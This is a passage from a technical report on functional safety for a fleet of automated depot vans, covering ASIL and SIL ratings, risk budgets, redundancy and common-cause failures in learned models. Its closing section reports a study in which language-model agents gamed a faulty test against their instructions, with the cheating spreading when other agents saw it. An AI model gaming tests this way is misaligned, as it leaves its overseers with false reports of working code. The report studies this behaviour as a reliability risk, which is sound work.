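| 1. A worker steps into a lane and the van does not brake | 0.7 seconds if the van is five metres away | C3 |
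| 2. A van brakes hard for no reason and its load falls on a worker | About half a second for a box to fall 1.5 metres | C3 |
| 9. A loader lets one van pass and steps out in front of the next | 1.4 seconds if the next van is ten metres away, and the loader does not expect it | C3 |
| 10. The fleet restarts while workers are standing among the vans | About 1.4 seconds if a van is one metre away and accelerates at 1 m/s² | C3 |

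The operator could improve the rating for the planner fault by changing the site. If a simple controller in each van enforced a limit of 6 km/h near crossings, a worker who noticed only when the van reached the stop line would have 2.4 seconds to move, and one who was watching would have almost ten seconds. The team could then test whether at least 90% of workers get clear and, if they do, rate the planner fault C2. The speed limiter would have to meet the higher ASIL, as the steering limit did on the motorway truck.

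## Deriving an ASIL and a SIL, and comparing them

Once the team has rated an event for severity, exposure and controllability, it can read the ASIL from a table in ISO 26262. A SIL takes more work because under IEC 61508 the team must first decide how much risk it will accept. The depot needs both, since the operator analyses the site under IEC 61508 and the van under ISO 26262. A supplier will also eventually offer a part that has a SIL where the team needs an ASIL, or the reverse.

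### Reading the ASIL table

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

Half of the 36 combinations need only QM, and one leads to ASIL D. Schildbach gives a shortcut that reproduces the whole table. If none of the three classes is zero, the sum of their numbers gives the result: 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* uses the example of S3, E3 and C2, which add up to 8 and give ASIL B. S3, E4 and C0 add up to 7, which would be ASIL A, but the event gets no ASIL because one of its classes is zero.

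Adding the classes works because most steps in exposure and controllability stand for roughly a factor of ten, so addition roughly multiplies the probabilities. The severity classes have no such basis, but the table gives a step in severity the same weight as the others.

The rounding is so coarse that situations taking up 1.1% and 9.9% of a van's time are both E3, although a fault is nine times as likely to coincide with the more common one. At the depot, a van spends 5% of its time at occupied crossings, which is well inside the E3 range, so a moderate measurement error would not change the ASIL.

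| Depot event | Ratings | Sum | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One van's steering fails at an occupied crossing | S3 E3 C3 | 9 | C |
| A planner fault that can reach every van sends one over an occupied crossing | S3 E4 C3 | 10 | D |
| 1. A worker steps into a lane and the van does not brake | S3 E4 C3 | 10 | D |
| 2. A van brakes hard for no reason and its load falls on a worker | S2 E3 C3 | 8 | B |
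| 9. A loader lets one van pass and steps out in front of the next | S3 E4 C3 | 10 | D |
| 10. The fleet restarts while workers are standing among the vans | S3 E3 C3 | 9 | C |

The steering fault and the planner fault can kill the same worker at the same crossing. The planner fault gets the higher level because its exposure rating uses the fleet count. If the 6 km/h limit near crossings lowers the planner fault's controllability rating to C2, its level falls to ASIL C.

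The fleet restart could kill several people, but it gets a lower level than a single van that fails to brake, because restarts are less frequent and the number of victims is not an input to the table.

The ASIL D rating for event 9 applies only when a malfunction contributes to the event, for example when a controller fails to enforce the minimum gap between vans. If everything works as designed but the gap is too short, the event falls under ISO 21448, which does not assign integrity levels.

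### What the SIL bands mean

IEC 61508 defines each SIL by a range of failure figures. A band includes its lower limit but not its upper one.

| SIL | PFD, for functions that seldom act | PFH, for functions that act often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per hour |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour |

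A demand is an occasion when the function has to act. The two columns divide at one demand a year. The vans' emergency braking acts on most shifts, so the team must use PFH for it, even though "on demand" seems to describe how a brake works.

The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the number of hours in a year (8,760), so they give similar failure rates at one demand a year. At that rate, a function with a PFD of 0.01 misses one demand in 100 years, and a function with a PFH of 10⁻⁶ fails about once in 114 years.

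Railway engineers use the same hourly bands. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), who work for the train maker Alstom, list them in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* as tolerable hazard rates "per hour and per function". They cite the driverless Copenhagen Metro, where door control is SIL 3, and speed control and interlocking (which keeps trains off conflicting routes) are SIL 4. The depot's planner does a similar job to the interlocking, although a van at 25 km/h can hurt far fewer people than a train.

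### Choosing a SIL with a risk graph

Suppose each van also has a backup scanner with its own brake circuit. It acts only when the van is about to hit somebody and the ordinary emergency braking has not reacted. The team needs a SIL for this function.

The risk graph is a decision tree with four questions. Each path ends in a SIL, a finding that no SIL is needed, or a warning that one safety system is not enough.

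| Question in the risk graph | Nearest ISO 26262 rating | Answer for the backup scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence: how bad is the harm? | Severity | One death |
| Occupancy: how often are people in the danger zone? | Exposure | Always, when the scanner has to act |
| Avoidance: can people get out of the way? | Controllability | Hardly ever |
| Demand rate: how often would the event happen without this function? | None, though exposure by frequency comes close | 0.5 times a year per van |

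IEC (2026) describes the methods in Part 5, including this kind of graph, as simplified illustrations of general principles. The team therefore has to calibrate the graph before using it, by giving words such as "slight" and "frequent" numerical limits and checking that each path leads to a risk the operator accepts.

A team can easily count the same fact twice in a risk graph. The scanner only has to act when somebody is in front of the van, so the demand rate already includes the presence of a person. If the team also gave credit for the lanes being empty most of the day, it would halve or quarter a risk it had already reduced. It could make a similar mistake with avoidance if its accident figures already leave out people who jumped clear.

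The demand rate is harder to settle. The table gives 0.5 demands a year for one van, but the rate for 40 vans is 20. The team will follow different branches of the graph and reach different SILs depending on which rate it uses, and the graph's four questions don't specify which is right. The same problem is easier to see when the team works with numbers.

### Starting from a target frequency

A team can also calculate the SIL from the frequency of harm it is prepared to accept. In the assumed case, one demand in ten would kill somebody if the scanner did nothing, and the operator's target for this hazard is at most one death in 1,000 years. The expected number of deaths is:

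deaths per year = demands per year × PFD × share of unprotected demands that kill

Rearranging gives the highest PFD the team can allow:

PFD = target ÷ (demands per year × share that kill)

For the same scanner, van and accident, the SIL depends on whether the team applies the target to each van or to the whole fleet. For each van, the result is 0.001 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.02, which is SIL 1. For the whole fleet, there are 20 demands a year, so the result is 0.001 ÷ (20 × 0.1) = 0.0005, which is SIL 3.

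| Vans covered by one target | Highest PFD for each scanner | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 2 |
| 40 | 0.0005 | 3 |
| 400 | 0.00005 | 4 |

The difference also affects how often the operator has to test the scanner. For a single device that fails dangerously at a constant rate and whose failures stay hidden until someone tests it, the PFD is about half the failure rate multiplied by the time between tests. If a scanner fails once in a million hours, the operator could meet the per-van figure by testing it every 40,000 operating hours, or five and a half years. To meet the fleet figure, the operator would have to test it every 1,000 hours, or about every seven weeks. For the scanner to reach SIL 3, its developers also have to meet the standard's requirements against systematic failures.

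The demand rate depends on the planner. A retrained planner that takes vans closer to people might raise it from 0.5 to two a year for each van, and the team would then have to use PFH. It can assume that each dangerous failure causes one missed demand before somebody repairs the scanner. Since one missed demand in ten is fatal, the target allows one missed demand in 100 years. At 7,300 operating hours a year, a per-van target is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Sharing the target among 40 vans lowers this to 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ for each van. These figures again correspond to SIL 1 and SIL 3, so the choice between a per-van and a fleet-wide target matters more here than the exact demand rate.

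By the same arithmetic, a single central device that could stop any van would need only SIL 1, because there would be one device to fail instead of 40. That may be too low. The calculation assumes that demands arrive one at a time and that someone repairs the device after the first demand it misses. If a planner fault sent several vans at people in the same minute, one failure of the central device could lead to several deaths.

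If the operator accepted only one death in 100,000 years from this hazard, the fleet calculation would give a PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is below the band for SIL 4, the highest level. The team should then reduce the demand rate or the consequences, perhaps with barriers or slower vans, because no one could show that a scanner met this target.

### Whose risk the target limits

If each of 40 vans kills someone once in 1,000 years on average, the fleet kills someone once every 25 years. A loader who crosses the lanes all day is exposed to all 40 vans, so her risk depends on the whole fleet. A per-van target still has some appeal for a manufacturer, which sells vans one at a time and may not know how many a customer will run.

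If 50 workers share the risk equally, the per-van target gives each of them a 1 in 1,250 chance of being killed each year, or about 3% over a 40-year career. Under the fleet target, the chance is 1 in 50,000 each year and 0.08% over a career. Only the fleet target protects a worker who meets every van, so the operator should set the limit for the site first and then divide it among the vans.

The operator should divide by the largest number of vans it expects to run. Buying another 40 would halve the permitted PFD to 0.00025, which is still SIL 3, but a scanner that only just met the old limit would no longer be adequate. A site limit can also hide differences in risk between workers. If the people who load trailers at night face most of the demands, the operator should calculate their risk separately.

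ISO 26262 also contains a target, which is implicit in the ASIL table. Werling and colleagues reconstruct its order of magnitude from the standard's hardware limits and find that it is in the range of minimum endogenous mortality. This benchmark starts from the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die, about 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year. One-twentieth of that rate, spread over 400 hours of driving a year, is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour.

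That may be a sensible limit for somebody who spends 400 hours a year in one car. The depot's vans together run 292,000 hours a year, so at that limit they would kill someone about every 137 years. Werling and colleagues also point out that the implicit target is the same for each hazard, however many hazards there are. With ten hazards at that limit, all correctly rated, the depot could expect a death about every 14 years.

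### Why conversion tables mislead

There is no official conversion between ASIL and SIL. The Association for Advancing Automation's *When Automotive Safety Meets Machinery Safety* says that ASIL D has no direct equivalent on the SIL scale and any mapping needs a structured technical analysis. Engineers still convert between the two because they want to use car parts in machines, and conversion tables are easy to find.

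The obvious way to check such a table is to compare failure rates. According to Schildbach, ISO 26262 allows 10⁻⁸ random hardware failures per hour for ASIL D and 10⁻⁷ for ASIL B and C. Another possible basis for comparison is diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that the equipment detects by itself.

| ASIL | Target for random hardware failures | SIL with matching PFH | SIL with matching diagnostic coverage | SIL in common tables |
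|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | None | None | 1 or lower |
| B | Below 10⁻⁷ per hour | 3 | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| C | Below 10⁻⁷ per hour | 3 | Between 2 and 3 | 2 or 3 |
| D | Below 10⁻⁸ per hour | 4 | 3 | 3 |

ASIL D matches SIL 4 by failure rate, but most conversion tables equate it with SIL 3. This is partly justified, because its diagnostic requirements match those of SIL 3 and a part built for an ordinary car may have no redundancy. A cautious table may therefore help a buyer who wants a first impression of a part. But such a table puts ASIL B and C in the same PFH band and has no place for ASIL A, so any single conversion is hard to defend.

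The hourly figures also cover slightly different failures, since the ISO 26262 figure includes certain combinations of faults that the IEC 61508 figure leaves out. ISO 26262 has no low-demand mode, so a car maker uses an hourly rate even for an airbag, which may never have to act and would have a PFD under IEC 61508.

Schildbach gives another set of rates for parts that a manufacturer wants to accept because of their record in use. The limit is one incident per billion hours for ASIL D, ten for C, 100 for B and 1,000 for A. Converting from these rates would place ASIL C in the SIL 4 band and ASIL D beyond it. The depot could not use its own records to accept parts this way, because its fleet would need more than 3,400 years to accumulate a billion hours.

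An example from Werling and colleagues shows how far apart the two scales can be. When a lane is partly blocked, the system is allowed to fail in at most one of two million encounters. A car meets this situation about once in 50 hours, so under IEC 61508 it belongs in the PFH column, and the permitted rate of failures to react is 0.02 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁸ per hour, on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4. Under ISO 26262, the same event is rated S3, E2 and C3, which gives ASIL B. A common conversion table equates ASIL B with SIL 1 or 2.

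Part of the gap comes from the target Werling and colleagues chose for the example, one death in a billion hours. Any conversion has this difficulty, because a SIL depends on a target the team chooses, while an ASIL depends on one the team cannot see or change. Werling and colleagues suggest that a revised standard could link ASILs to failure rates and let developers set the target separately, as IEC 61508 does. For now, the labels are easy to confuse, and their own paper reprints the IEC 61508 bands in a table column headed "ASIL".

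When a supplier offers the depot an "ASIL D, equivalent to SIL 3" brake controller, the team should ask for the rate of dangerous failures, the test interval, the yearly operating hours that the supplier assumed, and what the controller does after a fault. Schildbach notes that ISO 26262 was written mainly for functions that can safely switch themselves off. Such a controller may rely on a driver to take over, but the depot vans have no driver.

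### What a function achieves and how often it works

The standards also differ in how they use the word "integrity". In IEC 61508, a safety function reduces risk, and its integrity is the probability that it performs as specified when needed. Salem and colleagues argue that ISO 26262 merges risk reduction and integrity in the ASIL. The standard specifies how rigorously engineers must develop a function, but not how much the function must reduce risk.

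A scanner with a range of only two metres could have excellent integrity and still hardly reduce the risk. At full speed, the van covers two metres in 0.3 seconds, so it will hit the worker even if the scanner works every time. A scanner with a longer range would reduce the risk more, even if it failed slightly more often.

The effect on the depot calculation is large. With 20 demands a year, one in ten of them fatal, the unprotected fleet would kill two people a year. A scanner with a PFD of 0.0005 reduces this to one death in 1,000 years, but only if it prevents the collision every time it works. If it detects just 90% of people, the result is:

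2 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9995) ≈ 0.2 deaths per year

That is one death every five years, 200 times the target. Making the hardware ten times more reliable would barely lower this rate, because nearly all the remaining deaths involve people the scanner does not detect even when it is working.

Under IEC 61508, the team can avoid this mistake by writing one requirement for what the scanner must achieve, such as stopping a fully loaded van before it reaches a person anywhere in its path, and another for how often it may fail to do so. An ISO 26262 team can write an equally precise safety goal, but the ASIL will not show whether the goal is that precise. Salem and colleagues therefore want teams to assess the risk reduction of each measure separately from its integrity.

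For learned perception, the two requirements are difficult to separate because engineers may class a missed person as either a limited function or a failure. If the hardware team counts only broken scanners and the software team counts only bugs, neither team will count the missed person.

### A frequency budget for each type of incident

The scanner calculation assigned the whole target of one death in 1,000 years to a single hazard. The depot has other hazards, so the operator needs a way to divide the target among them. *The quantitative risk norm*, by Warg and colleagues, provides one. It proposes replacing the S, E and C ratings for automated vehicles with explicit frequency limits.

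The team begins by dividing possible harm into consequence classes, such as light injury, severe injury and death, and sets a maximum frequency for each. It then sorts every possible incident into types and gives each type a budget. One type can contribute to several classes. In an invented example from the paper, 70% of low-speed collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. For every class, the contributions must stay below the limit:

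sum over incident types (budget × share that leads to this consequence) < limit for this consequence

Each incident type becomes one safety goal, with its frequency budget in place of an ASIL. For example, one of Warg and colleagues' goals is to keep collisions with vulnerable road users at speeds under 10 km/h below a stated frequency.

For the depot, a simple risk norm might look like this, again with assumed figures:

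| Incident type | Budget per year | Share fatal | Deaths per year | Share severe | Severe injuries per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van hits a person at 6 km/h or more | 0.005 | 10% | 0.0005 | 40% | 0.002 |
| Van hits a person at under 6 km/h | 0.02 | 1% | 0.0002 | 9% | 0.0018 |
| Load falls on a person | 0.01 | 2% | 0.0002 | 18% | 0.0018 |
| Any other harm from the vans | 0.0005 | 10% | 0.00005 | 40% | 0.0002 |
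| Total | | | 0.00095 | | 0.0058 |
| Limit for the site | | | 0.001 | | 0.01 |

The faster collisions are now limited to one in 200 years. If the backup scanner faces 20 demands a year, its PFD must be at most 0.005 ÷ 20 = 0.00025. This is half the earlier figure because the other incidents take up the rest of the limit.

The team can also work out the permitted probability that a van hits someone who steps in front of it. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) divides the average time between encounters by the required time between accidents. Suppose a worker steps in front of each van once in 20 operating hours. The fleet is allowed one faster collision in 58.4 million van-hours, so the permitted probability is 20 ÷ 58.4 million, or about one in 2.9 million encounters.

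Two barriers can share this requirement. The ordinary braking may miss one person in 730, which produces the example's 0.5 demands per van per year, and the backup scanner may miss one in 4,000 of the people the braking misses. Multiplying these rates gives one in 2.9 million, but this is valid only if the scanner is no more likely to miss those people than anyone else.

#### What the budgets make easier

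A risk norm stays valid when the operator retrains the planner, because a budget of one collision in 200 years, unlike an exposure rating, does not depend on the route the vans take. The safety goal stays the same, but the operator still has to show that the new planner meets the budget.

The incident types can also cover every case by definition, since every collision with a person happens either below 6 km/h or at 6 km/h or more. Warg and colleagues regard this as a major advantage over listing operating situations, which are practically endless for an automated vehicle. The advantage is limited, because a team can write a catch-all row such as "any other harm" without knowing which harms belong in it. The team still needs STPA or a similar method to identify them, and Warg and colleagues accept that engineers still need scenario analysis when they design the solution.

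Collisions caused by a worn brake, a software bug or a camera that misses someone in low sun all count against the same budget, so the team does not have to sort the causes between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 before adding them up. Warg and colleagues also use budgets to criticise the rule that requirements normally inherit the ASIL of their safety goal. An ASIL A goal could lead to thousands of software elements, each developed to ASIL A, and the total chance of failure would grow with their number while the label stayed the same. Budgets make that growth visible because the elements' shares have to add up to the total.

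Adding frequencies also gives the correct expected number of deaths for a fleet even if the vans fail together, because expected values add up whether or not events are independent. But the sum does not show whether people die one at a time or together, so the depot would still need a separate class for accidents with several deaths. Warg and colleagues tentatively suggest that an incident involving several parties can be counted as several two-party incidents, which gives the right total but does not show that they happened together.

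Some incidents are also difficult to assign. If stationary vans block a walkway and a worker goes round them into the path of another van, the van that hits her may not have caused the accident. Warg and colleagues acknowledge that incidents a vehicle causes between other road users are harder to define. The depot's operator owns all the vans, so it can count the accident against a single site budget. Two companies sharing the yard would have to agree whose budget it counted against.

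The budgets also raise questions of fairness. Warg and colleagues say it would hardly be acceptable to meet a low overall limit if all the people killed were children, because children are harder to detect. A depot operator could unknowingly meet its limit in a similarly unfair way if its vans were worst at detecting people who kneel to secure loads. A separate limit for the most exposed group would prevent this, but the team would need enough data about that group to apply it.

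#### Whether anyone can verify them

The strongest practical objection is that nobody can check the budgets directly. The depot would have to run for about 600 years without a faster collision to show with 95% confidence that such collisions happen less than once in 200 years. The operator would replace the vans and retrain the planner many times in that period.

The budgets also include systematic failures. Werling and colleagues point out that there is no broadly accepted statistical method for validating software reliability, so a team can reserve part of the budget for software faults but cannot show that the software stays within that part.

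Warg and colleagues reply that a numerical goal still allows qualitative evidence, including the ISO 26262 measures against systematic faults. They also expect objections to an explicit number of permitted deaths, and answer that current standards already imply such limits. That is a fair defence of stating the number, but the number remains just as hard to verify. A budget is therefore more convincing as a way to divide a target than as a claim about the finished depot's safety.

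Counting near misses partly solves this problem. The risk norm can include incidents that injure nobody, such as a vehicle passing within a metre of a person at more than 10 km/h. If the depot's limit for such passes is one a week, the operator can see within a few months whether the fleet meets it. But it is hard to know how many near misses correspond to one collision, and a new planner may change that ratio. It could keep a comfortable distance from people nearly all the time and then hit somebody with no near misses beforehand.

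Gyllenhammar and Fredriksson propose checking the norm while the vehicles are running. They link an automated vehicle's driving policy to a continuous estimate of whether the vehicle is meeting its risk norm, given its capability and the conditions outside. They tested the idea on a case in which a pedestrian unexpectedly walks into the road. A depot van could similarly slow down when its camera is dirty or a crossing is busier than usual. The estimate would be only as good as the van's information about its own weaknesses, and *A Formal-Methods Approach* notes that using the norm this way assumes an automated driving system already exists. The operator would therefore still need an initial budget before the first van enters the depot.

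## Assigning safety goals to agents and checking their independence

An ASIL or a frequency budget sets how dependable the depot's protection must be. The team still has to decide what the vans must do in each hazardous event and which part of the depot is responsible for it. Two parts can share a demanding safety goal only if they rarely fail together, and agents that run similar learned software often fail together.

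### From a hazardous event to requirements

The team gives each safety goal an ASIL, a safe state and a fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI).

| Hazardous event | Safety goal | ASIL | Safe state | FTTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planner fault sends a van over an occupied crossing | A van shall not drive into a person | D | The van stands still short of the person | 2.3 seconds |
| 10. The fleet restarts while workers are standing among the vans | Vans shall not move off while people are among them | C | All vans stand still with drive power off | 1.4 seconds |
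| 7. All the vans stop at once and block an ambulance | Vans shall not block an emergency route | B | The route is clear | A few minutes |

The ASIL for event 7 assumes that an ambulance comes to the depot a few times a year (E2) and that nobody has shown workers can clear the vans in time (C3). Event 1, in which a van does not brake for a worker, can share a safety goal with the planner fault. A shared goal takes the highest ASIL of the events it covers.

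Goals about components are less useful. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) derives goals for driverless cars, such as reliably detecting objects in previously unseen scenarios. A van could detect the worker reliably, as that goal requires, and still drive on. The goal also doesn't specify a safe state or a deadline for reaching it.

The FTTI for the planner fault is the 2.3 seconds that the van needs to cover 16 metres at full speed. If a loaded van slows at 3 m/s² on a wet floor, it needs 8 of those metres to stop, so it has to start braking within about 1.1 seconds. Engineers can now write functional safety requirements, which Mohan defines as independent of implementation.

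| Part | Requirement for the occupied crossing |
|---|---|
| Planner | Send no path through a crossing that its data show as occupied |
| Van | Detect a person ahead and start full braking within 1.1 seconds, whatever path it has received |
| Network | Deliver each path with the time of sending, so that the van can reject an old one |
| Supervisor | None, because she needs about five seconds to assess an alarm |

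The supervisor does have a part in the goal for event 7, where she has minutes to act. That goal conflicts with the one for event 10, since the vans must stay where they are for the workers but move for the ambulance. The team has to settle this conflict in advance, for example by having the supervisor release only the vans on the ambulance's route, at walking pace and with their scanners active.

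### Whether a whole fleet can safely stop

Stopping is usually the safe state for one vehicle, but many vehicles in a fleet can stop at once, as happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 when a substation fire cut power to about 30% of the city.

Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. During a December power outage in San Francisco, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and a spike in these requests created a backlog, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The Voice of San Francisco, a local news outlet, reports 1,593 stoppages among just over 800 cars, and a staff of about 70 remote assistants. Each stoppage lasted at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026).

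The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* lists the consequences. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. One emergency official spent 53 minutes on hold to Waymo's hotline.

No car had to break down for this to happen. Each one made a cautious request that would have been harmless on an ordinary day, but the power cut made hundreds of cars send requests at once. The remote assistants were a shared fallback, so the fleet lost much of its backup when it needed it most. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that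 treats every car as independent.

The stoppage in Wuhan on 31 March 2026 looks more like a single technical failure. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped at the same time, some on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours. Reuters (2026) reported the next day that police blamed a "system failure" and were still investigating its cause. Nobody reported injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles running into the stopped cars.

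A safe state also has to last. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked San Francisco traffic in July 2026. In November, Waymo acted earlier, reducing its fleet before a storm and then pausing the service. Even so, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026) lists one car blocking a flooded junction and another disabled.

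At the depot, "stop where you are" should apply only when a person or an obstacle is in the way. Otherwise, the van should go to a reserved place that leaves emergency routes and walkways clear. A place 50 metres away takes 30 seconds to reach at 6 km/h. The planner may be the part that has failed, so each van needs its own place stored in advance, and 40 vans need 40 places so that no two head for the same one. The operator should also set the order in which vans leave, because a van at the mouth of a lane blocks everything behind it.

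### Splitting an ASIL between two parts

Developing a whole braking system to ASIL D is expensive, and for a learned component it may be impossible. ISO 26262 allows ASIL decomposition, in which a team divides a requirement between two redundant parts, each with a lower ASIL. In a label such as ASIL B(D), the letter in brackets is the original level.

| Split of ASIL D | Example in a van |
|---|---|
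| B(D) + B(D) | Two different obstacle detectors, each developed to ASIL B |
| C(D) + A(D) | A main detector at ASIL C and a simpler one at ASIL A |
| D(D) + QM(D) | A conventional monitor at ASIL D and learned driving software at QM |

If QM counts as 0 and the levels A to D count as 1 to 4, each split adds up to 4. The arithmetic is only a memory aid, since nobody derived these combinations from failure rates.

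Each part must be able to meet the original requirement by itself. A detector for the left side of the van and another for the right side don't qualify, because only one detector covers a worker on the left. The two parts must also be sufficiently independent. Engineers have to look for common causes of failure and for failures that spread from one part to the other, and show that neither can make both parts fail. The targets for random hardware failures stay at ASIL D, as do the requirements for integrating and testing the two parts together.

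Suppose both detectors send their commands to one brake valve. If the valve sticks, it doesn't matter how different the detectors are. The team can split the detection requirement, but the valve keeps ASIL D unless the van has a second way to brake.

IEC 61508 has a similar rule for systematic capability, a component's protection against built-in faults. Two sufficiently independent components with capability 2 can together count as capability 3. The standard allows an increase of only one level, however many components the team adds.

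For the depot, D(D) + QM(D) is the most practical split. The monitor in the van must meet the full ASIL D requirement, and the operator can retrain the learned software without having to justify an ASIL for it. The planner is outside the scope of ISO 26262, so the team should not assign it part of the van's ASIL either.

### What a shared cause does to redundancy

IEC 61508 uses the beta factor (β) to estimate how much redundancy is worth. It is the fraction of a channel's dangerous failures whose cause also disables the other channel. If each of two channels fails with probability p when it has to act, then:

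probability that both fail ≈ ((1 − β) × p)² + β × p

If two independent channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, both fail together once in a million. If 10% of each channel's failures share a cause, the formula gives 0.0009² + 0.0001, or about one in 10,000. Joint failures are then about 100 times more frequent, and nearly all of them come from the shared causes.

| β | Both channels fail about once in |
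|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 demands |
| 1% | 91,000 demands |
| 10% | 10,000 demands |
| 50% | 2,000 demands |
| 100% | 1,000 demands |

When shared causes dominate, adding the second channel only multiplies the failure probability by about β. If β is 10%, the failure probability falls to about a tenth of its single-channel value, no matter how well the second channel performed in its own tests.

The depot's ordinary braking misses one person in 730, and the backup scanner was supposed to miss one in 4,000 of those people. If the cause of the braking's miss also makes the scanner miss in 10% of those cases, both fail once in 7,300 encounters instead of once in 2.9 million. The fleet would then have about two of the faster collisions a year, when its frequency budget allows one in 200 years.

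Part 6 of IEC 61508 contains a checklist that gives estimates of β from 0.5% to 10%, based on factors such as physical separation, different technology and maintenance. However, the method covers hardware-related causes, and a checklist score cannot replace measuring how often two neural networks miss the same person.

### Why learned models share their errors

Two copies of one frozen network give the same answer when they receive the same image, so their β is 100% for anything the network has learned wrongly. Giving each copy its own camera helps a little, because a worker hidden from one camera may be visible to another, but the network can still misidentify a kneeling loader from every angle.

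In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) measured both kinds of redundancy in simulated driving. They took 2,000 images from each of five cameras mounted within 60 centimetres of the car's centre. One detector with the central camera was wrong on 19.4% of objects, counting both missed objects and false detections.

| Setup | Objects on which every channel was wrong |
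|---|---|
| One detector, one camera | 19.4% |
| Same detector, two cameras | 15.5% |
| Same detector, five cameras | 9.7% |
| Two different detectors, one camera | 9.6% |
| Five different detectors, one camera | 4.4% |

Using two different detectors instead of one removed only about half of the shared errors, which corresponds to a β of roughly 50%. If the errors had been independent, the two detectors would both have been wrong on the same 3% to 4% of objects, and five detectors of similar quality would all have been wrong on well under 0.1%.

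The detectors were small, had high error rates and were tested in a simulator, so the depot shouldn't adopt 50% as its own β. The results may also be too favourable, because they assume the system always picks the right answer when its channels disagree. With real voting rules, the five-camera system scored worse than the single central camera on a standard accuracy measure.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when those came from different companies. A safety comparator that stops the van when two channels disagree would not detect such shared mistakes.

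Voting does not solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer.

Testing channels in pairs can also underestimate how often a larger group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to pairwise failures predicted 2.3%. The true rate is uncertain with only 17 such problems, but a depot team with three or more channels should count how often all of them fail together rather than infer it from pairs.

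*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that models from separate companies make similar errors because they have overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architectures. It found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions, though some answers may have leaked into the training data. Two vision networks for a depot might have less in common than language models, which are trained on much of the same public internet data. But if both suppliers train on the depot's own recordings, and loaders seldom kneel in them, both networks will probably perform poorly on kneeling loaders.

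Different sensors don't remove the problem completely. Werling and colleagues give the example of radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) both missing a stationary object because the algorithms struggle to separate it from the background. Both sensors could miss a loader standing still beside a wall for the same reason.

### When one agent copies another

Using the beta factor means assuming that a channel has the same failure probability whether it operates alone or in a group. This assumption can be badly wrong for agents that read each other's work.

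Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 language-model agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and required agents to report if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it made its code pass anyway.

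When working alone, 7% of the agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model weights were the same throughout. An engineer who tested the agents one at a time and multiplied their failure rates would have greatly underestimated the chance of them failing together.

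Catching the cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved just one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record copied it, though it was nearly always labelled as rejected by the reviewer. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the share of cheats at 12%.

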